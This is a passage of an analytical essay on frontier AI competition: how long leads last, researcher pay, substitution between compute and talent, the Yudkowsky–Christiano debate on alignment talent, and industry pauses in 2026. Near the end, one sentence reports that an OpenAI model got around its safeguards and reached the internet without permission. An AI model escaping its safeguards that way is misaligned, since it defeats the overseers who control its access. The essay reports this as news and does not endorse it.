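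The decompositions mostly stop in 2023, before reasoning models. Ho and Berg estimate that reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, though reasoning models also cost more to run. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the AI research group Epoch AI, combines dozens of tests into one score. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason in this way. Reasoning was evidently another large advance, and at least two other companies had reasoning models within months of the first.

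### How long a lead lasts

Current leads in AI are short. GPT-4, released in March 2023, held the highest score on the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models after that, up to June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead since GPT-4, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but companies often overtook their own models. OpenAI's o1 replaced the company's own o1-mini, which had led for 96 days, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months in all. Judging by the scores and release dates, it also seems to have led from April to November 2025 with four successive models. Epoch AI counts even a tiny increase in score as a change of leader, which shortens the leads further. The seven-week figure therefore measures how often somebody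 releases a slightly better model, and is a much weaker guide to how long rivals need to match a company.

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is a more useful measure. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained weights, so anyone can run them. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. The average lag was four months, up from three between 2023 and October 2025. It was six months under a stricter rule that required the open model to score higher than the closed one it was catching up with.

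Both figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train with the public tests in mind. The leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves. Other comparisons give a similar range:

- Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023, and by between four and 14 months at different times, in a separate comparison by Epoch AI.
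- In computer security, the best open model was six to seven months behind, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.
- On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, as Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated.

The followers had the leader's results to learn from, so they might have taken longer than three to seven months to reach the same point if the leader had never existed. They knew which problems could be solved and roughly how much money it would take, and they could read whatever the leader published. Some may also have trained their models on the answers of a rival's model, a practice called distillation. Researchers also move between companies and take what they know with them.

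If rivals would need three years to find a method by themselves but only four months to copy it, the lag would be four months, the same as if they had been about to find it anyway. A defender of the great-man account would also expect many quick followers, since on that view the rare ability lies in being first. The lag is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how much longer rivals would have taken without the leader. They would usually have taken at least that long, unless the leader's success drew them away from work that would have produced the method sooner.

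The four-week gap between the two variational autoencoders is much stronger evidence than any of these lags, because the second group had finished most of its work before it heard about the first group's. For the large companies, the equivalent evidence would be dated internal records showing what each was working on before its rivals announced a result, but few such records are public.

Some of this may become clearer as leaders make copying harder. In October 2026 Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and several companies now hide their models' chains of reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports estimates that the gap between Chinese and Western models, currently three to six months, could grow to as much as nine. If the gap does grow once copying is difficult, the followers had probably been relying on the leaders' work. But the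 United States has also been restricting Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, and a chip shortage would widen the gap even if those companies had never copied anything. Several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress.

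## What individual researchers are worth to AI laboratories, 2023 to 2026

AI companies will pay a surprising amount for one researcher, given that rivals usually catch up within months. By 2025, reported offers ran to hundreds of millions of dollars. This seems to support the great-man account, though a company that hires a famous researcher may also be paying for knowledge of a rival's methods or for help in attracting other people.

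### How many ideas the leaders think are missing

In August 2025 a CNBC interviewer asked Sam Altman what the most sought-after researchers knew that others didn't. According to *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025), he replied that companies were betting that "a handful of algorithmic ideas" stood between them and superintelligence, and that a "medium-sized handful of people" could find them. He didn't fully share that assumption, guessing that tens or hundreds of thousands of people could do this kind of work. He said some companies had decided to go after "a few shiny names".

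Both of Altman's numbers could be right. Many people may have the ability, but few have had the chance to prove it, because that takes a job at a company with enough compute. The economist Marko Terviö argued in 2009 that pay can become very high when people reveal their talent only on the job, because employers bid for those who have already succeeded instead of trying newcomers. If AI is like this, the companies are short of proven researchers and could produce more of them by giving more people a chance. Altman also had a reason to play down the famous names, since Meta was trying to hire his researchers.

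Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators and a co-founder of OpenAI, gave new ideas more weight. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could reliably improve their models by making them larger. He thought AI was now returning to an age of research, this time with big computers. He said the experiments behind the Transformer had used no more than 64 graphics chips, so a company with good ideas may not need the largest data centre to test them, though the Transformer's advantage was still modest at that scale. Sutskever was then running a new company, Safe Superintelligence, which depended on investors believing that ideas matter more than size.

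Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in late 2025 that scaling might be enough but that he suspected one or two more breakthroughs would be needed. He usually expected AGI in five to ten years. Under the waiting-time model, that range is too narrow for someone who expects two breakthroughs. If they must come one after the other and take seven and a half years in total on average, the chance that they take between five and ten years is only about 36%. His range makes more sense if breakthroughs become more likely as companies add researchers and compute.

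None of the three men named anyone whom AI could not do without, so their remarks are about lumpiness and not about particular people.

### What the companies paid

The best-known figure also comes from Altman. Ma quotes him as saying in June 2025 that Meta had made huge offers to many of his staff, some with signing bonuses of $100 million and yearly pay above that. Lucas Beyer, one of the researchers who moved to Meta, publicly denied receiving such a bonus.

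Newspapers reported larger sums for a few people. According to the New York Times, Meta offered about $250 million over four years to Matt Deitke, who was 24. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called the newspaper's description of the offer inaccurate. Tulloch turned the offer down but joined Meta a few months later.

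| Deal | Reported price | Basis for the figure | What else the buyer got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Character.AI, 2024 | $2.7 billion | Press reports | A licence to the start-up's technology and some of its staff |
| Meta and Scale AI, 2025 | $14.3 billion | Announced by the companies | 49% of a company that prepares training data |
| Meta's offers to OpenAI staff, 2025 | $100 million or more for some | Altman's claim | Knowledge of OpenAI's methods |
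| Meta's offer to Tulloch, 2025 | Up to $1.5 billion | Press report that Meta disputed | Knowledge of Thinking Machines' plans |

Each of the two largest sums paid for more than a single hire, though people often treat them as the price of one person. Google's deal brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's eight inventors, who had left in 2021 to start Character.AI. It also brought back his co-founder, Daniel De Freitas, and paid the start-up's investors. Meta's sum was an investment in Scale, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead a new superintelligence group. Wang had built a business and was not known for research, so the sum is weak evidence of what discoveries are worth.

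Some of the people Meta hired from OpenAI had worked on reasoning models there. They knew which methods had worked and, perhaps more usefully, which expensive experiments had failed. This knowledge is valuable to a company that is behind, but it adds nothing to what the field as a whole already knows. It is valuable only if the company would have taken a while to work out the same things itself. A high price for such knowledge is therefore weak evidence against the strongest version of the parallel-discovery account, in which every competent group is about to find the same method.

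Deitke's case is more revealing because he had few secrets to bring from a leading competitor. He had worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its methods, and at a small start-up. Meta was presumably paying mainly for what it expected him to do. But the size of the offer shows only what Meta expected, and Meta could have been wrong.

A famous hire may also persuade others to follow. After the Nazi dismissals, German departments that had lost their stars struggled for decades to attract good scientists, and Meta may have been paying to avoid the same problem. If so, part of a star's pay is a recruitment cost. The first few people to join a new group are worth more for recruiting than later hires of equal ability.

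### The fall in Alphabet's shares

Outlook Business' *Alphabet Loses $270 Bn After Google AI Departures* (2026) reports that Shazeer announced on 16 June 2026 that he was leaving Google again, this time for OpenAI, less than two years after the $2.7 billion deal. Three days later John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, said he was leaving for Anthropic. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) describes Shazeer as a co-lead of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models.

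Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, then fell by as much as 7%, and analysts questioned whether Google could keep its key people, according to the Daily Tribune's *Google shares tumble amid talents exit* (2026). The Financial Express' *Why Google lost $270 bn in a day* (2026) puts the loss at between $250 billion and $270 billion at one point on 22 June. That is nearly a hundred times the price of the Character.AI deal.

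Outlook Business dates the fall to Friday 19 June, but American stock markets were closed that day for the Juneteenth holiday. The date matters because investors had already had two full trading days to react to Shazeer's departure before the long weekend. Monday was their first chance to react to Jumper's departure and to an interview with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, which the Wall Street Journal published on Sunday. Nadella suggested that AI models were becoming commodities, which would hurt any company that had spent heavily on building them. One day's share price isn't enough to tell how much each piece of news contributed to the fall.

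Investors were also worried about Alphabet's spending. According to the Financial Express, the company planned to spend between $180 billion and $190 billion in 2026, mostly on AI. Its first-quarter free cash flow, the money left after such spending, had fallen 47% from a year earlier to $10.1 billion. The shares had already been falling since their record high on 18 May.

Even if the departures caused the whole fall, it would not measure what the two men were worth to science, because both kept working in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic may have gained what Google lost. Investors may also have taken the departures as a sign that two well-informed insiders thought Google was falling behind, which would be bad news even if both men were easy to replace.

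Jumper's best-known achievement, AlphaFold 2, also seems to be one that others would have reached fairly soon without him. DeepMind first demonstrated its accuracy in late 2020, and by July 2021 David Baker's group at the University of Washington had published a program that was nearly as accurate. But Baker's group had built on what DeepMind had said publicly about its design, so the gap of about eight months is closer to a minimum estimate of the delay.

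### How teams built around famous hires have done

Meta's spending followed a disappointing model, Llama 4, in April 2025. The new group's first model, Muse Spark, came out a year later, as Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). By November 2026, about 17 months after the hiring began, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. So the hires had not put Meta in the lead, though it might have fallen further behind without them. At least two recruits had returned to OpenAI within weeks.

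Google did better after Shazeer's return in August 2024. Its Gemini 3 Pro led many public rankings when it came out in November 2025. But Google also had its own chips, thousands of other researchers and an enormous advertising income, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the improvement was due to him.

OpenAI's case is more informative because it lost people. Sutskever, his fellow co-founder John Schulman and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, left in 2024, and Meta hired about a dozen more of its researchers in the summer of 2025. OpenAI still seems to have had the highest-scoring model from April to November 2025. This is evidence that none of them was indispensable in the short run. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because OpenAI's methods already included much of their work when they left, and the full effect may take years to appear, as it did for the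 coauthors of life scientists who died.

DeepSeek built its reasoning model without famous researchers. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his staff were mostly recent graduates of leading Chinese universities, doctoral students and people a few years into their careers. They may have been exceptional people who were not yet well known, and they were following OpenAI, which had already built a reasoning model.

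These comparisons are hard to interpret because companies don't hire star researchers at random. Meta made its largest offers when it was behind, whereas a company in the lead can attract good researchers for less. Famous hires might therefore be more common at struggling companies even if they improve every company they join.

### Research taste

Many people in AI think the best researchers differ from others mainly in *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results. A researcher with good taste drops a bad idea after a small test, while a colleague with less of it spends another month on the idea. Taste is hard to measure because nobody sees the results of the experiments a researcher decided not to run.

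For *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the forecasting group AI Futures Project surveyed eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It asked how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher than if everyone were as good as its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast, including a factor of 3.25 from better choice of experiments. The survey was small and informal, and respondents were guessing about a hypothetical company. The question also concerned the whole staff, so the survey didn't measure how much one more top researcher would add.

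The group gave taste a larger role in a later model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines it as skill in choosing research directions and in selecting and interpreting experiments. The model assumes that taste follows a lognormal distribution, in which a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. It then multiplies the average taste of all the company's researchers by the amount of experimental work they can do.

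When taste is averaged across a company of 1,000 researchers, replacing the best researcher with a median one lowers the average by only about 0.25%. But senior researchers also choose experiments for other people. If the best researcher chose a tenth of the company's experiments, and the other choices were of average quality for the company, putting a median researcher in that job would lower the value of the company's research by about 20%.

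A sensible company would promote the second-best researcher rather than a median one. On this distribution, the second-best has about 3.4 times the median's taste, and the loss would be only about 2%. Both accounts are partly right about this company. It needs someone with rare ability to direct the research, but which person does so hardly matters as long as the company can identify the next-best researcher.

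These calculations assume that taste is a single, lasting quantity. It probably depends a lot on recent experience with similar experiments, so someone with excellent taste in language models in 2020 might have ordinary taste in 2026. A researcher who moves from proteins to chatbots may also have to rebuild much of their taste.

### How far researchers and compute can replace each other

The value of a better researcher also depends on how much research is limited by compute. If every chip is already busy, even a brilliant researcher may have to wait to run experiments. But someone who designs smaller and better experiments can get the same answer with less compute.

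Economists measure how easily compute and researchers can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of compute falls by 1% relative to wages, a company will use about σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is 0, the company needs the two in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. When σ is above 1, it can make up for a shortage of one fairly easily by using more of the other.

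To see how this affects talent, let K be a company's compute, L its number of researchers and q their quality, all equal to 1 at the start. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research cost and salaries for a third, the usual formula for research output is:

output = [⅔K^r + ⅓(qL)^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 0.5, r is −1. Doubling quality turns the sum in brackets into ⅔ + ⅙, or ⅚, so output rises to 1.2. The table repeats this calculation for other values of σ.

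| σ | Output if quality doubles | Output if quality rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 2.15 |
| 2.58 | 1.30 | 3.18 |

Doubling the quality of researchers raises output by 30% at the highest σ and has no effect when σ is zero. When σ is 0.5, output can't exceed 1.5 however good the researchers are, because they would run out of compute.

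The value of 2.58 comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee, so compute and labor look like good substitutes.

But the models also grew. If researchers must test ideas on models close to full size, the relevant price is that of one such experiment, which rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution at all. Allowing for errors in the data, values up to about 0.7 would also be consistent with the estimate.

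The second estimate rests on an especially weak assumption. Data on how much compute each company used for research weren't available, so the paper set it at a third of the company's training compute in every year. As a result, the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed in the data, which makes it hard to learn how companies respond when experiments become scarcer. Both estimates also treat all staff as equally good, so they can't show whether compute is a better substitute for ordinary researchers than for great ones.

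A later paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), calls these findings inconclusive, although Whitfill and Wu are among its authors. It cites estimates that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, and that about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. It suggests that companies publish staff numbers by seniority and separately for researchers and engineers. It also proposes asking managers how much faster research would go with twice the researchers or twice the compute.

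*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also calls the evidence mixed, because nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that a shortage of compute for experiments could hold research back, but leaves that possibility out of its model.

The informal surveys suggest that cutting researchers' compute slows their work, but less than proportionally. Six AI safety researchers told Kokotajlo and Lifland that with a tenth of their compute they would work at about 60% of their current speed. The two forecasters guessed that the figure would be 40% at the leading companies, whose research uses more compute.

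The formula also counts a better researcher as several ordinary ones. That is reasonable for someone who writes code twice as fast, but not for someone who chooses experiments that are twice as informative. In the AI Futures Project's model, this second ability, or taste, multiplies the value of every experiment, so doubling it doubles research output even when σ is zero. A shortage of compute would then make taste more valuable, because each experiment is harder to replace. Much of the disagreement about star researchers is therefore about whether they work faster or choose better experiments.

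### Why a small edge can justify very high pay

Researchers direct far more compute than they did in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Annualized, that is about a 90-fold increase. Much of this compute serves customers, but the amount used for research must also be very large.

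Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on experiments and would lose 2% of its research output if its best research director left, as in the example of the second-best replacement. If Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed correctly how much research slows with less compute, the company would need about 5% more compute to make up for the loss, which would cost $500 million a year. The company would save money by paying the director $100 million to stay, even though the next person in line is nearly as good.

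If the company had spent only $100 million on experiments, the same edge would have been worth $5 million. Pay can therefore rise a hundredfold without researchers becoming any better or any harder to replace. In 2008, Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier made a similar argument about chief executives. They estimated that replacing the 250th most talented chief executive with the most talented would raise a company's value by only 0.016%, but that in a very large company this was enough to explain a big difference in pay.

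A researcher can also be highly paid even if her discovery would have come only slightly later without her. Suppose she finds a way to cut her company's computing costs by 10%, and that without her the company would have copied the method from a rival three months later. If the company would otherwise spend $10 billion a quarter on computing, having the method three months earlier saves it $1 billion. But if it keeps the method secret and the rival's discovery comes no earlier as a result of her work, nobody else gets the method any sooner.

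## Whether alignment needs exceptional people, and whether one actor's restraint matters, 2022 to 2026

A company that pays a researcher a fortune to improve its models can usually tell within months whether the models got better. Alignment research often lacks that check. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that money therefore can't buy the people the field needs.

### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky made this argument in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Most of the list concerns technical difficulties, but the last few points are about people. He thought that most safety researchers chose problems on which they could appear to succeed, and that neither they nor their funders could tell good work from bad, so another billion dollars would mostly add noise.

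He also doubted that famous scientists would help. He argued that people most easily earn a reputation for genius in fields where results quickly show who is right, and that they may do much worse without that feedback. He also thought the ability he was looking for was so rare that most geniuses would probably lack it. He therefore expected little from paying "legible geniuses" from other fields $5 million each, though he conceded that very talented people who were young, interested and well read were more likely to help than a random person.

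Poor judgement of this kind can make extra researchers much less useful. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one research idea in 100 is good, and that reviewers accept 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, they would accept nine good ones and 99 bad ones, so only one accepted idea in twelve would be worth building on. Doubling the number of researchers would double both figures and leave that proportion the same, so a field could grow quickly while its researchers still didn't know which results to trust. If reviewers accepted only 1% of the bad ideas, nearly half of the accepted ideas would be good.

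Yudkowsky took his list as evidence that the right people are rare, because he thought a core alignment researcher could have written it without prompting, and nobody else had. But other people who knew these points had little reason to publish them when he was already famous for making them. He had also tried and failed to find a replacement for himself before his health got worse. He wrote that in a world likely to survive, half the people going into string theory would have worked on alignment instead and made real progress. So part of his complaint was that too few able people had turned to the problem, which is Merton's second condition.

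### Christiano's reply

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepted much of this. He agreed that AI might well disempower humanity and that many safety projects avoid the hardest problems. He also agreed that companies could probably sell useful AI without solving alignment, so ordinary product failures wouldn't force them to solve it in time.

He disagreed mainly about what researchers can learn before the first attempt that has to work. He thought they could learn a lot by trial and error, for example by building small models that fail in the ways researchers fear, or by testing whether they understand what happens inside a network. He also thought that in almost every field it is much easier to check a solution than to find one. If that holds for alignment, a rare person may still have to supply an idea, but ordinary researchers can recognise and develop it.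 Otherwise, Yudkowsky's worry about reviewers applies.

Christiano thought Yudkowsky had relied too much on his own experience of failure. He argued that society had spent very little effort on alignment, and that MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. MIRI had looked for a formula for corrigibility, the property of letting people correct or shut down an AI, and hadn't found one, but Christiano considered this weak evidence that nobody could. He also questioned Yudkowsky's judgement of how science works, noting that Yudkowsky had bet against the existence of the Higgs boson and had expected a small group to build advanced AI.

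Christiano denied that only Yudkowsky could have written the list. Six months earlier, his organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), had published a report describing at least ten difficulties of the same kind. About half of these matched some of Yudkowsky's 20 or so technical difficulties. The shared items were multiples in a loose sense, but the two men had argued about AI for years, so their work was hardly independent. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AGI Ruin* had a similar doubt about a well-known 2019 paper on the risks of learned optimization, and suspected that Yudkowsky would see it as a publishable version of something he already knew.

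The overlap gives a rough idea of how much both lists missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch and checking what share of a second catch is marked. If half of ARC's ten difficulties were on Yudkowsky's list of 20, his list may cover about half of all such difficulties. That would make 40 in total, of which the two lists together include only 25. This assumes that the lists were independent and that every difficulty was equally easy to notice. Both assumptions are probably wrong, and each error would make 40 too low. On this estimate, the field needed more people looking for problems, however good the first two groups were.

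Christiano's reply, too, closely resembled something another person had written. When Yudkowsky's list came out, one reader privately wrote down his objections to it, and he later found at least ten of them in Christiano's post.

### The researchers that safety teams want

MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, interviewed about 30 people in the field for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024). It divided researchers into connectors, who turn a vague worry into a research agenda; iterators, who run good experiments quickly; and amplifiers, who manage and communicate so that others get more done. Safety teams at the largest AI companies most wanted iterators, and so did most small groups. Organisations with more than about ten staff tended to want amplifiers first.

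This fits Christiano's picture of alignment as ordinary cumulative research. But teams hire people to pursue the agendas they already have, and few will advertise for someone to argue that those agendas are wrong. If Yudkowsky is right that most of these agendas avoid the real problem, more iterators would only speed up work on them.

Anthropic has also behaved as if many engineers can do safety work. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), by the end of November 2026 it had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Some of this work, such as fixing the 18,000 internal security flaws the company had dealt with, gives quick feedback, so the reassignments are poor evidence about the kind of research that Yudkowsky thought lacked the right people.

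### Waiting for smarter people

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, think the present generation shouldn't try to align AI at all. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* pointed out that they want a worldwide halt to advanced AI until people have become more intelligent, through biology or uploading (copying a human mind into a computer). Those smarter people would then work out how to align AI.

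Yudkowsky and Soares give their reasons in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Such people might notice when they were fooling themselves, and expect an idea to work only when it would. They point out that Einstein reached general relativity by thinking hard about slight evidence, long before satellites made the theory's effects obvious.

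Einstein is a less encouraging example than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. He needed eight years and Grossmann's mathematical help, and he published wrong equations before the right ones. The error did no harm in physics, but they think a comparable one with superintelligence would kill everyone. They could reply that this is why they want people better than Einstein. But his advantage may have been an unusual willingness to question what other physicists took for granted, and nobody knows whether raising general intelligence would increase that willingness.

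Yudkowsky and Soares expect a large number of enhanced researchers to need years or decades, and they say the plan can't help if somebody builds superintelligence in 2028 or 2032. In a statement to a US Senate forum, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, called the research effort that alignment requires "plausibly multi-generational". Outside MIRI, the Berkeley Genomics Project promotes research into choosing or editing the genes of embryos, partly because smarter people might make AI safer. A child born that way in 2032 would probably not lead a research team before the late 2050s. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan from the AI Futures Project that would delay superintelligence only to 2040. That would allow about 14 more years of ordinary research, too few for any plan that starts with embryos. Enhancing adults would be quicker if anyone finds a method that works.

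Yudkowsky and Soares say they are very uncertain whether enhancing human intelligence would succeed. They also take seriously the worry that a small group of exceptionally able people might seize power. In response, they propose starting with people who are visibly altruistic, raising their intelligence slowly and putting them in well-designed institutions. They argue that smarter humans would still have human motives, which nobody can assume of an AI.

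Another objection is that if governments could stop advanced AI for several decades, ordinary researchers would have those decades too. On the parallel-discovery account, many more people with much more time might solve alignment without enhancement. The proposal is clearly better than giving more researchers more time only if no number of people at today's level of ability could solve alignment, which is the point Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree on.

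### Which discoveries to learn from

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, started the 2024 LessWrong thread on highly counterfactual discoveries because he wanted to know how a researcher can change what happens. He argued that someone with that goal should study singletons, while multiples are better for predicting the course of science because they show which discoveries would have come anyway.

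One contributor replied that singletons are hard to verify, because rivals usually stop once a discovery is public, and suggested three kinds of evidence that might be convincing. Everyone in a small field might say they had not been close to the result. A lost manuscript might turn up forty years later and still strike experts as a major advance. Or a neglected subject might suddenly produce important discoveries after someone spent a billion dollars on it. But the colleagues may be too generous, and they can't know what their students would have found. The donor may also have chosen the subject because it was about to succeed.

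Wentworth's method also suffers from survivorship bias. Studying Shannon shows how one person succeeded on a problem that hardly anyone else was working on, but not how many people spent their careers on such problems and found nothing. A discovery is more likely to matter if the problem was neglected, but choosing such a problem may also make it less likely that a researcher discovers anything.

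Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, had asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum which discoveries were furthest ahead of their time. He suggested allowing for the pace of science, so that a ten-year lead in the twentieth century would be about as impressive as a fifty-year lead in ancient Greece. One reply pointed out that a long delay can also mean nobody much needed the result. In 1899 Frank Morley found that if you divide each angle of a triangle into three equal parts, the lines nearest each side meet at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Greek mathematicians could have understood this, yet everyone missed it for 2,000 years. It might have stayed unknown for centuries longer without Morley, and science would have lost very little. A researcher who wants to make a difference should therefore care about the length of the delay multiplied by the result's yearly value.

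### If I don't, someone else will

The same calculation applies to people who want to slow a technology down. A researcher who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast may refuse to work on making it more capable. The usual objection is that someone else will do the work. If a field of 100 equally productive researchers is expected to take ten years to make an advance, one refusal delays it by only about five weeks, or less if the company hires a replacement who is nearly as good.

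Five weeks may still be worth having. If each extra year of preparation lowered the risk of a catastrophe by one percentage point, five weeks would lower it by about a tenth of a point. That would be a large effect for one person's choice of job if the catastrophe would kill billions of people.

Small delays can also add up to more than their sum. If 30 of the 100 researchers refuse and nobody replaces them, the expected wait rises from ten years to 14.3. The delay is 4.3 years, compared with three years from adding up the effects of 30 separate refusals. The effect is easier to see with ten equal companies:

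| Companies that stop | Expected wait | Delay added by the last one to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1 years | 1.1 years |
| 2 | 12.5 years | 1.4 years |
| 5 | 20 years | 3.3 years |
| 9 | 100 years | 50 years |

"Someone else will" is therefore most accurate when nobody else is holding back, and it becomes less accurate with each company that stops. But the calculation assumes that the remaining companies don't expand. If they hire the staff and buy the chips of those that stop, the delay could almost disappear. Joint limits prevent this by binding every company, which is the main reason to prefer them when many groups can make the same discovery.

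On the great-man account, a single refusal matters much more, because a researcher who accounts for half of the total rate of discovery can double the wait by refusing.

Nuclear physicists twice tried to withhold results around the start of the Second World War. In early 1939 Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep secret their measurements of the neutrons that uranium releases when it splits, because enough neutrons would make a chain reaction possible. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris made the same measurement and published it. In 1940 Szilard persuaded Fermi to withhold the finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, decided against using graphite, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them down, but withholding the graphite result could have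 worked because no other group had published it.

### How far a lead allows a company to wait

AI companies have used a version of the replaceability argument too. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing more capable models. Semafor reported that the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

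If AI companies progress at the same speed and don't learn from one another, a pause by the leader delays the world's most advanced model by the length of the pause or the length of the lead, whichever is shorter. Suppose the leader is three months ahead. Stopping for six weeks causes a six-week delay, but stopping for a year causes a delay of only three months, because a rival gets there first. A company in second place can't delay the most advanced model at all by stopping alone.

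But Anthropic's condition works badly as a rule for everyone, because no company would pause if each waited for a comfortable lead and leads lasted only weeks. The calculation also leaves out the risk from the company's own model, which extra safety work can reduce whatever its rivals do. It probably also understates the delay if the followers rely on copying, since they would have less to copy once the leader stopped.

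Anthropic had already held back its Mythos model, from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

### The calls for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four largest AI companies had endorsed slower development within nine hours. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei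 thought even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to improve alignment.

The two governments whose support he most needed were not interested. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, from November until at least January. He said no security incident had prompted the delay, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders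 proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put their lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. By the simple rule about pauses and leads, a joint halt by American companies would gain six to 12 months at most, which is less than the year or two he hoped for. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* had estimated a longer lead, one to two years, because the United States had about ten times as much compute. If that is still right, American companies could gain that year or two by themselves, but they would use up their whole lead. If not,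 China would have to slow down too.

The actual delay from Anthropic's pause is probably less than six weeks. UA.News reports that the company continued smaller experiments, which Amodei said would make up some of the lost time. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original date or the new one. But the company had also told investors in its October prospectus about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would have carried legal risk.

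Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. If a company produces such a model every four months, a 14-day wait would add at most 12% to each cycle, and a 60-to-90-day wait would add 50% to 75%. The real slowdown would be smaller because researchers could keep using the previous model.

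### What a joint limit would have to cover

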